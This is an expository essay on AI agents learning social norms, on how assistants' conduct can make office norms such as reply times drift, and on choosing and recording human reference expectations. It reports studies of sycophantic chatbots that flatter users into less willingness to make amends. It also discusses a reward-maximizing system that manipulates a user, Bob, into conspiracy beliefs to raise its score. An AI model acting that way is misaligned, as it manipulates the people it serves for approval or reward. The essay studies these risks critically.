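# Keeping AI norm learning anchored to human expectations

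## How AI agents learn social norms and come to influence them

A social norm is an informal rule of conduct that people follow because they expect others in their group to follow it and to think that people should. Norms apply, for example, to how long a colleague may take to answer a message and how someone should return a favor. AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user with some independence, increasingly act in situations where norms apply. Engineers can build these agents to infer norms from what people do, what they object to and what they say is proper. A system that infers norms in this way and acts on them is a norm learner.

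When many AI agents learn norms from recorded behavior, some of that behavior is their own, and some is human behavior they have changed. The norms they learn can then move away from what people expected, and people's expectations can also change, without anyone having chosen this. Either change is called drift when AI conduct causes it. To limit drift, designers can keep a fixed set of human judgments, filter out AI-generated data, give extra weight to interactions among humans, estimate what the norm would be without AI, or periodically ask people again what they expect. How well these methods work depends on how the agent learns and how its conduct feeds back into its data.

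### The expectations behind a norm

In *The Rules We Live By*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006) counts a regular pattern of behavior as a norm only if people's preference for following it depends on what they expect of others. Brushing her teeth does not qualify, because she does it whether or not she expects others to. Her preference about pay does depend on others, since she would not ask for pay in proportion to her education if she expected her co-workers to go by seniority.

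Take a rule R, a population P and a type of situation S in which people's interests partly conflict although all of them could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions. Each of these people knows that R exists and applies in S. Each of them also prefers to conform to R in S, provided that he or she holds two beliefs:

- an empirical expectation, that enough others in P do conform to R;
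- a normative expectation, that enough others in P expect him or her to conform, in the sense of thinking that one ought to.

Some people act on the second belief only if they also think others may punish or reward them. Punishment for breaking informal norms ranges from gossip to ostracism. In *Game theoretic accounts of norms*, Bicchieri and Sontuoso describe the same two beliefs as a first-order belief that people will behave in a certain way and a second-order belief that they ought to.

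On this definition, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it, because it depends on what people would prefer to do if their expectations held. This also means that a norm learner cannot directly observe what it is trying to learn. Behavior is evidence of people's expectations, but it is poor evidence for prohibitions, because when a prohibition succeeds there is no act to observe. As Bicchieri notes, an observer cannot tell whether people avoid an act because of a rule or for some other reason without finding out what they believe. People have the same trouble, since they often form empirical expectations from the visible results of conduct. If something else produced those results, they go on believing that others comply, even though compliance may have dwindled. For example, someone who receives a prompt reply may not know whether a colleague or the colleague's assistant wrote it.

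An agent needs this knowledge because its instructions leave out most constraints. A manager who tells an assistant to handle routine messages doesn't say how fast to answer, whom to copy in or which requests deserve a phone call, and would not think to. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such omissions in a small case. Ninety-six people played a game in which one player steers a pedestrian and another a vehicle toward the same crossing. Players lose points for changing speed, the first across earns 50, and a collision wipes out both scores and adds a penalty. The researchers took 6,924 decision points from 3,456 of these encounters and put a language model in one player's place, with a prompt that described the task but gave no guidance on how to treat the other player.

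None of the five models tested matched the human balance between avoiding collisions and getting across first. Three ran a higher risk of collision than people did but got across first no more often. A fourth got across first more often but took more risk to do it, and the fifth avoided collisions by yielding too much. The researchers then compared successful encounters with failed ones and identified three principles, including that the player with the better position and speed goes first and the other yields. All five models coordinated better when the prompt included these principles. Most of the five were lighter versions built for speed, and the recorded human could not react to the model's move, so the gap may be a different size for stronger systems or in live encounters. Even with a full description of the task, though, the models lacked something that the human players brought to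 it.

### Learning norms by watching others

The Yang team extracted the principles and supplied them, but an agent can also extract them itself. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) describe a method for this and test it in a simulated orchard. Agents earn reward by eating apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. Each agent has a marked territory, and its appearance shows one of three roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian". The agents learn in four steps.

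1. The designers supply a list of candidate norms, 68 in these experiments. Each is a yes-or-no test of an agent's conduct. Some are prohibitions, such as not stepping onto a cell that holds an apple on someone else's land. Others are obligations with a trigger and a deadline: a cleaner who finds the river more than 30% dirty has 20 steps in which to clean it. The learner begins with a probability of 0.05 for each candidate.
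2. For each candidate, the learner works out by planning how good every available action would be for someone who wants apples and also obeys that norm. It converts these values into probabilities with an exponential function, so that a costly action comes out as rare and not as impossible.
3. The learner watches what the others do and applies Bayes' rule. The new probability of a norm is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observed action if the norm holds. Compliance therefore raises the figure and violation lowers it. The learner updates each norm on its own, since weighing every possible combination of 68 norms would take far too much computation.
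4. The learner acts on its beliefs. In one version it obeys every norm whose probability has reached 0.95. In the other it draws a set of norms at random according to their current probabilities, obeys that set for a number of steps and draws again.

A made-up example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose a detour around a neighbor's apple is three times as likely if there is a norm against taking it as if there isn't. The learner starts with a probability of 0.05 that the norm exists, or odds of 1 to 19. Each detour it sees triples the odds, and the sixth raises the probability to 0.97, past the threshold. If the learner then sees one theft that is ten times as likely without the norm as with it, the probability falls to 0.79.

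For the third step, the learner makes the strong assumption that everyone else already knows the norms for certain and plans accordingly. Oldenburg and Tan acknowledge that the others may be guessing too, but they adopt the assumption because it lets the learner infer the rules directly, without inferring what each of the others believes the rules to be.

The assumption worked well in one respect when the learner had competent agents to watch. A single learner among three experienced agents picked up most of their five norms within 300 steps, while earlier trial-and-error methods needed millions. By the end of an episode, it had acquired 83% of the norms in force, on average. Yet only 32% of the norms it had acquired were ones the others practiced. Some of the rest were near-duplicates, such as the same rule with a different threshold. Others arose because the learner mistook the effects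 of circumstances for evidence about the rules. For example, it concluded that nobody may move while the river is more than 55% dirty, because the cleaners kept the river from getting that dirty and it never saw anyone move in such conditions. The same kind of mistake led it to underestimate a real norm. Farmers had a duty to pay their cleaner, but they had to run after the cleaner to do it and often failed, and the learner gave this norm an average probability of only 0.4.

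Oldenburg and Tan also ran an experiment without experienced agents, which matters more for the question of drift. Three learners, one in each role, started with a belief of 0.05 in every candidate norm and could learn only from one another. Each drew a fresh set of norms to obey every 15 steps. The researchers ran the simulation 13 times for 300 steps each. They plot beliefs for the five leading norms among those that ended at 0.95 or higher. The ordinary average across agents climbs gradually. The geometric average, which stays near zero as long as even one agent disbelieves, later rises sharply, which shows that the three agents have come to agree. Because the plot includes only norms that ended high, it shows how beliefs change when the agents reach agreement, but not how often they reach it.

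Agreement is possible because, in the third step, each agent assumes the others know the rules. Suppose the cleaner happens to draw the rule "do not move while facing east" and stands still. The farmer assumes the cleaner knows the rules, so it finds the pause easier to explain if the rule exists and raises the rule's probability. This makes the farmer more likely to draw the rule and stand still too. The cleaner counts the farmer's pause as independent confirmation, although the cleaner's own arbitrary choice led to it. If the agents modeled one another as guessers, each observation would carry less weight and this feedback would be weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* similarly describes human norms as equilibria that rest on self-fulfilling expectations, and adds that many norms persist although they are inefficient and even widely unpopular.

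The rule about facing east comes from the experiment itself, where it emerged in what appears to be six of the 13 runs. (The paper's table prints "0.46%", which makes sense only as a share of runs.) The three most frequent norms emerged in about eight runs. One usefully required egalitarians to clean the river, and the other two required everyone to stop moving when the river was very dirty. Many of the emergent norms were what the paper calls "silly", meaning that they served no function. Oldenburg and Tan suspect this happened because their agents were built to be reluctant to break any norm they believe in, which can keep a pointless rule in place. Three agents in a toy orchard with a prepared list of rules are a much simpler case than office assistants. Still, the experiment shows that learners who watch one another can become confident of a norm that no human ever held, and that their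 agreement doesn't indicate where the norm came from.

### Two routes from AI conduct to the learned norm

Those learners had only AI conduct to learn from. In practice, the data mix human and AI behavior, and AI conduct can influence learners directly or indirectly. The influence is direct when the data include an AI system's own behavior, as when an assistant's replies sit in the same message log as everyone else's. It is indirect when AI conduct changes what people do and expect, and their changed behavior enters the data. Removing every AI-written message from a log would eliminate the direct influence, but the remaining human messages could still carry much of the indirect influence.

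A further experiment by Oldenburg and Tan nearly isolates the direct route. They started with six agents, three of them experienced, and replaced each agent at the end of its life with a novice, so that learners came to learn mostly from other learners. A simple prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. The obligations died out even with lifespans of 600 steps, twice as long as it had taken to learn most of them from experienced agents. Agents who redrew their norms every ten steps often dropped an obligation halfway through carrying it out, which gave the others less to observe and weakened their belief in it. The loop thus eroded norms that had been in force at the start. Language models also bring biases from pretraining, the initial training on large bodies of text. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a simulation from the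 same year in which interaction among modern AI agents magnified these biases into a larger bias of the whole group. A slight lean shared by many copies of a model would be such a bias.

AI agents can influence norms indirectly only if people change. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, argues that AI already contributes to how norms arise, settle and spread, through recommendation systems, content moderation and writing assistance. The evidence from controlled studies is narrower than this broad claim about society.

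*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 4,171 participants and 83,411 decisions. Each participant played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate. The experimenters told some participants that their partner was a bot and others that it was a person. A program actually played every partner in these first ten rounds, so both groups faced the same behavior. The program always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or played tit for tat, cooperating first and then copying the participant's last move. Everyone then played ten more rounds with a new partner who was another participant.

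People who believed they had played with a bot cooperated less with the human who came next. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times those of the comparison group in the first study and 0.74 times in the second. At 0.74, a person who would otherwise cooperate half the time would cooperate about 43% of the time. The second estimate is more reliable. In the first study, people who had met a bot were also more likely to doubt that their next partner was real, which could account for some of the effect. That difference disappeared in the second study, where the experimenters paired people at random instead of by shared experience.

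The first partner's behavior also affected how participants treated the next one, about as strongly when they believed the first partner was a bot as when they believed it was human. Participants cooperated more with the new partner if the first had played tit for tat or cooperated consistently than if it had played randomly, though in the second study this difference faded by the middle rounds. Those whose first partner had consistently defected initially cooperated about as much as the random-play group, then less. Of these findings, this carryover is the closest to norm drift, since participants adopted some of the behavior they had encountered. However, the bots were simple and did not talk, and the experiment lasted less than 15 minutes on average.

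Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that the language models they surveyed endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, more than 2,400 people took part in the experiments. Some read a model's response to a written scenario, and others chatted about a conflict of their own with a flattering or a non-flattering model. Discussing a real conflict with the flattering model left people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. Making amends after a quarrel is a social norm, though saying that one is willing to do so is different from apologizing.

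Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, use the term "norm leakage" for findings like these, in which habits of communication that people acquire with AI systems carry over into how they address and judge other people. They propose that users practice curtness for efficiency, because a curt command gets as good an answer from a chatbot as a polite request. In their account, a flattering model strengthens the habit because it never objects and users never need to apologize to it, and users' approval of such models feeds back into training. Some of the clearest causal evidence they cite comes from *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024). In that study, 1,261 people wrote a funny caption with GPT-4, which the experimenters presented to some as an AI and to others as a person called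 Alex. Those who thought they had worked with an AI then rated a stranger's caption about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the others did.

Gu and colleagues present *norm leakage* as a hypothesis, in a perspective article that reports no new experiment. Most of their evidence concerns effects minutes after contact, and they say it is unclear how long these effects last or how large they are in the real world. The one four-week study they rely on found that heavier users socialized less with other people, but it had no group without AI, so it cannot show that AI was the cause. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that some people may practice patience with a chatbot, and that messaging platforms already rewarded brevity. *Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* goes further and describes the effect of people's behavior toward AI assistants on how they treat other people as itself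 unclear.

The experiments give good reason to think that contact with AI can change how people behave in the short run, but it is unclear whether the changes add up over months. It is also unclear whether norms changed along with behavior, because Harrell and Traeger counted cooperative choices and Tey's team collected ratings, and neither asked participants what they thought other people regard as right. On Bicchieri's account, though, people form empirical expectations from behavior they have observed over a long period, so a lasting change in behavior should eventually change at least the empirical half of the norm.

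### The reply-time example

A small calculation with invented values illustrates what the two routes do together. In this example, assistants in an office learn how long people may take to answer a work message. Let h be the time that people expect, with their empirical and normative expectations combined into one number, and let m be the assistants' estimate of h. Both start at 24 hours.

The assistants reply d = 2 hours sooner than the norm they have learned, as they might if a designer told them to err on the side of promptness. In each round, human expectations move a fraction a = 0.1 of the way toward the assistants' conduct, which is the indirect route. The direct route is the share p = 0.4 of the learner's data that is AI-generated. The learner cannot distinguish this data from human data, so it treats all of it as evidence of what people expect, much as the agents in the orchard took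 one another for experts.

Within a round the assistants act first, then human expectations move, and then the learner updates. With a prime for the new value:

h′ = h + a(m − d − h)

m′ = (1 − p)h′ + p(m − d)

In the first round, the assistants reply after 22 hours. Human expectations move a tenth of the way from 24 hours to 22 and reach 23.8. The learner's new estimate is 0.6 × 23.8 + 0.4 × 22 = 23.08. In the second round, the assistants reply two hours sooner than that estimate, after 21.08 hours. Expectations fall to 23.53 and the estimate falls to 22.55.

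Now suppose people ignore the assistants, so a = 0 and h stays at 24. The estimate stops changing when m = (1 − p)h + p(m − d), which gives m = h − pd/(1 − p). With these values, the learner's estimate settles at 22.67 hours, 1.33 hours below the human norm, because the fresh human data in each round keep it from drifting further.

With a = 0.1, h and m never stop falling. The gap between what people expect and what the learner estimates is g = h − m, and the two update rules give g′ = p(1 − a)(g + d). Since p(1 − a) is 0.36, the gap soon settles at 1.125 hours. The assistants then reply 3.125 hours sooner than people expect, and people's expectations move a tenth of that distance toward the actual reply time each round. Both h and m therefore fall by ad/(1 − p(1 − a)) = 0.31 hours a round.

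| Round | Human expectation h (a = 0.1) | Learner's estimate m (a = 0.1) | Learner's estimate m if a = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.00 | 24.00 | 24.00 |
| 1 | 23.80 | 23.08 | 23.20 |
| 2 | 23.53 | 22.55 | 22.88 |
| 5 | 22.61 | 21.49 | 22.68 |
| 10 | 21.05 | 19.93 | 22.67 |
| 20 | 17.93 | 16.80 | 22.67 |

If d = 0, the assistants do exactly what people expect, so neither route causes drift at any value of a or p. Drift starts only when the assistants deviate consistently in one direction, but even a small deviation is enough.

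The expected reply time falls without limit because the calculation has no term that pulls h back toward 24. Real people have their own reasons for wanting a day to answer, and at some point they would probably object. Without a term for this, the expected reply time drops below zero in round 78, which is absurd. None of the experiments gives a value for a either, so the example is better evidence about the form of the problem than about its speed.

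That form is awkward to monitor because the learner ends up closer to current human expectations when people follow the assistants (a gap of 1.125 hours) than when they do not (1.33 hours). A developer who surveyed the office every round and compared the answers with the learner's estimate would find a small error that had stopped growing, even though the norm would have fallen by six hours after 20 rounds.

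## Deciding which human expectations to hold the learner to

Whether the learner in the reply-time example has gone wrong depends on which expectations the developer meant it to match. The developer has to decide this before choosing a safeguard, because every safeguard compares the learner with some version of human expectations.

### Four possible targets

Consider a variant of the example. The accepted reply time has again fallen from 24 hours to 18, but assistants caused only part of the fall. Suppose that two of the six hours came from a new client whose staff answer quickly, and that the promptness of the assistants accounts for the other four. (These figures are invented too.) The developer could hold the learner to any of four norms:

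- The past norm is what people expected at a chosen date, here the month before the assistants arrived. It is 24 hours.
- The current norm is what people expect now, however they came to expect it. It is 18 hours.
- The counterfactual norm is what people would expect now if AI systems had not influenced them. The client would still have come, so it is 22 hours.
- The endorsed norm is what people would accept after learning how AI had influenced them. Nobody can calculate it from the other three. Suppose the staff hear the whole story, decide that they like quick answers to simple questions but resent the pressure on their evenings, and settle on 20 hours.

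Suppose the learner's estimate is 18 hours and a colleague has left a message unanswered for 21 hours. The assistant has to decide whether to send a reminder.

| Target | Norm | Error in an estimate of 18 hours | Is the reply late after 21 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past norm | 24 hours | 6 hours too short | No |
| Current norm | 18 hours | None | Yes |
| Counterfactual norm | 22 hours | 4 hours too short | No |
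| Endorsed norm | 20 hours | 2 hours too short | Yes |

The past norm is the easiest to defend with a document, but under it the client's two hours also count as an error, although AI had nothing to do with them. The current norm cannot reveal drift in people's expectations, because it changes with them. A developer who checks the learner only against fresh surveys has chosen this target, perhaps without realizing it. The counterfactual norm isolates the four hours that the assistants caused, but it describes an office that doesn't exist, so someone has to estimate it. The endorsed norm depends on what people hear about the history and who tells them.

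### Eight objectives and their flaws

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) work through a similar choice for one person and one AI system. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard formal model of step-by-step decision-making, which consists of states, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step. The system looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total score.

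Their version replaces the single reward function with a family of reward functions R_θ, where θ is the person's cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they rate the system's actions. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. The same person may therefore score the same step differently at different times, and the designer has to decide which score counts.

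In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob scores doing nothing at 10 and conspiracy theories at −100. A single exposure makes him a believer, and he then scores further exposure at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the system does nothing, he returns to his natural state. Suppose Bob scores each step by the preferences he has at the time. Leaving him alone for three steps then earns 30 in total, while showing him conspiracy theories three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes this total will turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, although he objects at the start.

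Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose instead of leaving the matter open.

| Objective | Which evaluations count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's evaluation at each moment | The system gains by making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's evaluation at the end, applied to every step | Earlier objections count for nothing, so influence pays even more |
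| Initial reward | The person's evaluation at the start, applied to every step | It can lock in early views or leave the person unhappy with the result |
| Natural shifts reward | The evaluations the person would have had without the system | It gives up on AI that helps people improve their views, and still allows some unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The evaluation at each moment, with a ban on changing how the person's views develop | Doing nothing may be the only policy left |
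| Myopic reward | The evaluation of the next step only | Quick influence such as clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged reward | One evaluation that the designer picks as correct | The designer has to justify the pick, and the system may still move people away from it |
| ParetoUD | All possible evaluations, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as doing nothing | Doing nothing may be the only policy left |

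The weakness of initial reward is the least obvious, because a system that ignores later changes of mind seems to have no reason to cause them. Carroll and colleagues illustrate it with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In the example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. A system that follows his initial view pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores every further step at −10.

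Anchoring assistants to the past norm has a similar side effect, because they still influence people, in this case toward their own earlier expectations. If the assistants in an office that has moved to 18 hours go back to replying after exactly 24, people's expectations move a tenth of the way toward 24 in the next round, to 18.6 hours.

Carroll and colleagues conclude from the eight comparisons that each objective either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical, and that there may be no straightforward solution. Their tiny examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't show how often it would fail in a real product. They also assume that the designer knows every reward function the person could come to have, and that the system always has the option of doing nothing. The first assumption arguably strengthens the conclusion, because the difficulty remains even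 when the designer knows exactly what people want.

Better data alone will not resolve this, as a companion example shows. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. She does not want her AI trainer to nudge her, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them. Her scores are the same as Bob's, yet many people would approve of nudging Diana and object to what happens to Bob, so no rule that uses only the scores can get both cases right. For the same reason, a developer cannot tell from a log of reply times falling from 24 hours to 18 whether the office is more like Bob or more like Diana. The developer also needs to know why people accept the shorter time.

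### From one person to a group

Four of the eight objectives roughly match the four targets. Initial reward corresponds to the past norm, real-time reward to the current norm, natural shifts reward to the counterfactual norm, and privileged reward to the endorsed norm. Carroll and colleagues do not draw this comparison. They remark only briefly that the model "seems easily adaptable" to the combined preferences of a group, and they do not adapt it themselves.

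A norm depends on what people believe about one another as well as what they want, so a model for groups would have to track both. Everyone in an office might prefer a 24-hour limit on replies and still answer within 18 hours, because each person believes that the others expect it. Combining their preferences would give a 24-hour limit, not the 18-hour norm they follow.

The cause of the problem can also differ. Carroll and colleagues focus mainly on systems that have an incentive to change the person because doing so raises their score. The assistants in the reply-time example have no such incentive, so removing such incentives would not prevent their kind of drift.

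Doing nothing is also harder to define for a group. For one person, it could mean switching the assistant off, but an office worker without an assistant still receives messages from colleagues who have one. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that habits of judgment people pick up from AI can spread through ordinary conversation and advice to family members and friends who never use it. If this is right, the counterfactual norm refers to an office where nobody has used AI and people know few others who have.

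The need to choose does carry over. Each of the four targets has the same main weakness as its counterpart, so holding the learner to a past norm can lock in a view that people have outgrown, and holding it to a current norm can reward the influence that produced that norm. Asking people again does not by itself help with the second problem because, as Carroll and colleagues note about retraining, someone who has already changed may ask for more of the same.

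### When people and AI change a norm together

Some would deny that the fall to 18 hours is a problem, because people have always adjusted their norms to their tools. An office that expects an answer within a day has already adapted to email, and nobody thinks the pace of postal mail is the true human norm. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a tradition in science and technology studies which holds that technologies and societies continually shape one another. If that is right, human norms were never free of technological influence, and the 24-hour figure is only the norm that someone happened to record.

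The empirical half of a norm strengthens this objection. Once people have sped up, someone who still expects colleagues to take a day is mistaken, and a learner held to 24 hours would act on that mistake. People and assistants also adapt to each other, and their influences are hard to separate. Someone who knows that her assistant handles scheduling overnight may stop checking her messages after dinner, and the assistant may learn to leave personal messages for her to answer in the morning. Removing the AI's influence would produce a norm for a working life she no longer has, rather than reveal her real norm.

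Anchoring can also do harm, because a fixed target would help preserve norms that serve people badly. In *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025) point out that the doctor-patient relationship has moved in recent decades from "doctor knows best" toward shared decision-making. An AI medical assistant anchored to the older expectations would defer to doctors in ways that few patients would now defend. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns the preferences of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot keeps encouraging those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

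Most of this can be granted. The joint change in the office still counts as drift, since AI conduct helped to cause it, but that alone is no reason to reverse it. The reasonable objection is that people have not noticed a change or would not endorse it. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues define drift more narrowly, as a gradual and often unnoticed shift away from a baseline toward a state that would not normally arise without the AI. They argue that people unaware of such a shift lose some of their agency. That description fits the reply-time example, in which a designer's preference for promptness changes reply times across the whole office without anyone there deciding that 18 hours would be better.

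The role of the designer also weakens the comparison with email. Earp and colleagues describe relationships with AI as layered, because a company stands behind the system and can change its behavior. After an update to Replika, a companion chatbot, the system stopped returning users' sexual advances, and some users said the change had hurt them. When email sped up correspondence, people adapted mostly to the conduct of other people. A company that sells assistants can change the conduct of every copy overnight, for reasons of its own. That control is a better reason to treat AI influence separately than the novelty of the technology.

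Endorsement is still hard to establish, because the change itself may have produced the approval. Carroll and colleagues report a disagreement about this in the literature on nudges, small interventions that steer people's choices. Paul and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if people judge afterward that it left them better off. Pettigrew replies that a manipulative nudge could pass this test by changing people's standards, and he proposes requiring their approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends his condition to long sequences of actions.

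Pettigrew's test settles the clear cases in the office example. The target should move if people would have welcomed an 18-hour norm beforehand and still welcome it, and it should stay if they reject the norm even after living with it. The hard case is a norm that people accept only afterward, because they would give the same answers whether they had learned something useful or merely got used to the pressure. Rejecting every norm that people would have refused beforehand would block the useful changes too. It makes more sense to treat the earlier refusal as a reason to tell people what happened and let them argue about it.

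### What people expect of machines

The reply-time norm governs how people treat one another. Assistants also need to know what people expect of assistants, because people can judge the same act differently when a machine performs it. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three studies of a dilemma in which doing nothing lets four people die and acting sacrifices one person to save them. Participants blamed a human more for acting, but a robot more for doing nothing. A robot that learned from the blame people direct at one another would therefore learn to do nothing in this dilemma, the choice people blame robots for more.

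A simple correction, such as telling machines to save the greater number, would not fix this. *Innocence over utilitarianism* covers eight experiments with 3,752 participants in which a robot had to choose whom to rescue and could not opt out by doing nothing. People thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent accident victim than of one that rescued the two people responsible for the accident. These experiments involve life-and-death dilemmas, so they give no guidance on reply times for office messages, but they do show that a developer has to measure people's expectations of machines directly.

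Expectations also depend on the job the machine is doing. Earp and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's loneliness and suggests looking for help elsewhere. This response seems badly wrong from a mental health service, but might seem a sensible limit from a math tutor. They add that norms between people developed when AI was largely absent, so it is unclear which will carry over. Their theoretical framework also predicts that human partners may come to seem unimpressive compared with AI, which does not tire and can respond faster.

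People in the office allow each other a day to reply because they sleep, have other work and sometimes need to think. None of these reasons applies to an AI assistant. Colleagues might expect it to answer a scheduling question within a minute, or they might want it to wait so that nobody feels pressed to respond at midnight. Data on how long people give one another cannot show which they would prefer. The learner also needs to record the norm for assistants separately from the norm for people. If it merges them, it may give assistants extra time that nobody thinks they need, or require people to reply at a speed that colleagues expect only of software.

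People's expectations can also depend on whether they know an AI is answering. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* describes a repeated prisoner's dilemma experiment in which bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, until the researchers disclosed that the partner was a bot. It also suggests that people may expect an artificial partner to cooperate while feeling less obliged to cooperate in return. If an assistant writes under a colleague's name, people will expect of it what they expect of that colleague, but they may have different expectations if the same reply is labeled as AI.

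Two of the four targets, the past norm and the counterfactual norm, are barely usable for norms about AI conduct. There is no past norm from before AI, because nobody had expectations about how fast an AI office assistant should answer before such assistants existed. The counterfactual norm makes little sense because expectations about AI that AI hasn't influenced would have to come from guesswork or fiction. A developer can pick a recent date as the baseline, but people's expectations on that date already reflect how existing products behave. That leaves the current norm and the endorsed norm, so the developer has to rely more on asking people and telling them what has shaped their answers.

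### Whose expectations count

Suppose the office has two norms instead of one, with engineers expecting an answer within 30 hours and sales staff within 6. If three quarters of the staff are engineers and the rest are in sales, the average is 24 hours. If the sales team grows until it makes up half the office, the average drops to 18. This is the same six-hour fall as before, but nobody has changed their mind and the assistants played no part. A learner that applied the average would also send reminders too early to engineers and too late to sales staff.

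Such differences are common. Earp and colleagues contrast a rural Chinese farming community, where neighbors may look after one another without keeping count of favors, with city apartment buildings, where neighbors may owe each other much less. Expectations of machines may also vary with age. Children are more inclined than adults to treat robots as real social partners, and younger people may be comfortable with AI in a wider range of roles. If so, an organization's norms for AI could change as older staff retire, even if no individual's expectations change.

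People within a group can also have opposed interests. A shorter limit helps whoever is waiting for an answer but burdens whoever has to write it. A manager who mostly asks questions and an assistant editor who mostly answers them may sincerely report different norms. A message log can hide this disagreement because the people who write the most messages supply the most data. Counting each person once removes that distortion, but it does not determine whether the learner should follow the manager's norm or the editor's.

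No statistical method can determine which human expectations the learner should be held to, but some choices are easier to defend than others. When two teams have different norms, the learner should learn each team's norm separately. For messages between teams, it can judge lateness by the norm of the person who owes the reply, who would otherwise face demands that their own colleagues don't make. Applying the faster norm everywhere would consistently push the slower team toward faster replies, as the assistants' early replies do, even if it might look polite.

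### Writing the target down

The people who will live with the norm should agree on a written target before anyone collects data. For the office, it could have five entries:

- Group: everyone who works in the office, with separate figures for engineering and sales, and with each person counting once however many messages he or she sends.
- Situation: a routine message from one colleague to another on a working day, which a person answers. Replies by assistants need a target of their own.
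- Date: the month before the assistants arrived. The record should also list later changes that had other causes, such as the new client.
- Kind of expectation: normative, meaning the longest wait that people believe their colleagues consider acceptable. The office should record the empirical expectation separately, since people may revise it as soon as they see faster replies, while still thinking that a day is fine.
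- Acceptable change: the target moves by more than two hours only if most people in each team approve after hearing how much of the change the assistants caused. If the same people would have refused beforehand, the teams discuss it before they vote. The office has to ask for that earlier opinion at the start, because people who have got used to 18 hours may no longer be able to say what they would have accepted at 24.

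## Keeping a fixed reference set of human judgments

A fixed reference set is a dated collection of human judgments or behavior that nobody alters after collection. A developer should build it before people are exposed to the AI, even without having decided how to use it. The office's written target, for example, refers to the month before the assistants arrived, and nobody can survey that month once it has passed. Staff can later only reconstruct what they used to expect, and a year of quick replies will affect what they reconstruct.

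### What to record

Each entry begins with a situation, such as a teammate sending a routine question on a Tuesday morning. Survey respondents then estimate how long the recipient can take before most people in the office would call the reply late, and how long recipients usually take. The first answer records the normative expectation and the second the empirical one.

The developer should keep every individual answer, because an average would hide a split like the one between engineers and sales staff. Individual answers also help the developer judge whether a later change is meaningful. If 50 people judge whether a reply is late and split evenly, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so a fall from 50% to 40% on that one item could be chance.

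Each entry also needs the date, the exact wording of the question and a description of who answered. Without the exact wording, a later survey may phrase the question differently and get different answers for that reason alone. Entries should ideally also note which AI tools respondents were already using, because people surveyed before the assistants were introduced had usually encountered other AI.

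Public datasets can supply situations and some of the judgments. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), the largest set discussed here, contains 104,000 one-sentence situations taken from two Reddit forums, a corpus of everyday stories and the headlines of the Dear Abby advice column. Crowd workers wrote 292,000 rules of thumb about these situations, such as that it is rude to run a blender at 5 a.m., and labeled the rules on 12 dimensions. One question asked what portion of people probably agree with the rule. This comes close to a normative expectation because it concerns other people's opinions rather than the worker's own.

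For 400 of the rules, the dataset has labels from 50 workers each, which show how much the workers disagreed. But only 137 workers took part in the whole project. Of these, 89% identified as white and 94% had spent ten or more years in the United States. Women, city dwellers and people with more education tended to predict wider agreement with a rule. The public release omits the workers' demographics, which a developer would need to adjust for these skews. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) relied on demographics obtained from the dataset's creators.

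Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NormBank*, worked in the opposite direction. They gave annotators a setting and a behavior, such as drinking coffee in a cafe, and asked for circumstances in which people would find it expected, okay or unexpected. For example, a customer may drink coffee there, but a barista on shift may not. They collected 155,000 norms from English speakers living in the United States in 2022. GPT-3, an early large language model, proposed the roles and most of the behaviors, so an AI system helped choose the questions that people answered. The label "expected" is also a problem for the office, because it covers both what duty requires and what is very likely to happen, which the reference set should keep apart.

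Long-running value surveys have better samples and go back further. The General Social Survey has covered American adults since 1972, and the World Values Survey has covered a growing number of countries since 1981. Both repeat many of their questions. But their questions are mostly about respondents' own views on matters such as family, religion and politics, and are too general to settle how late a reply can acceptably be.

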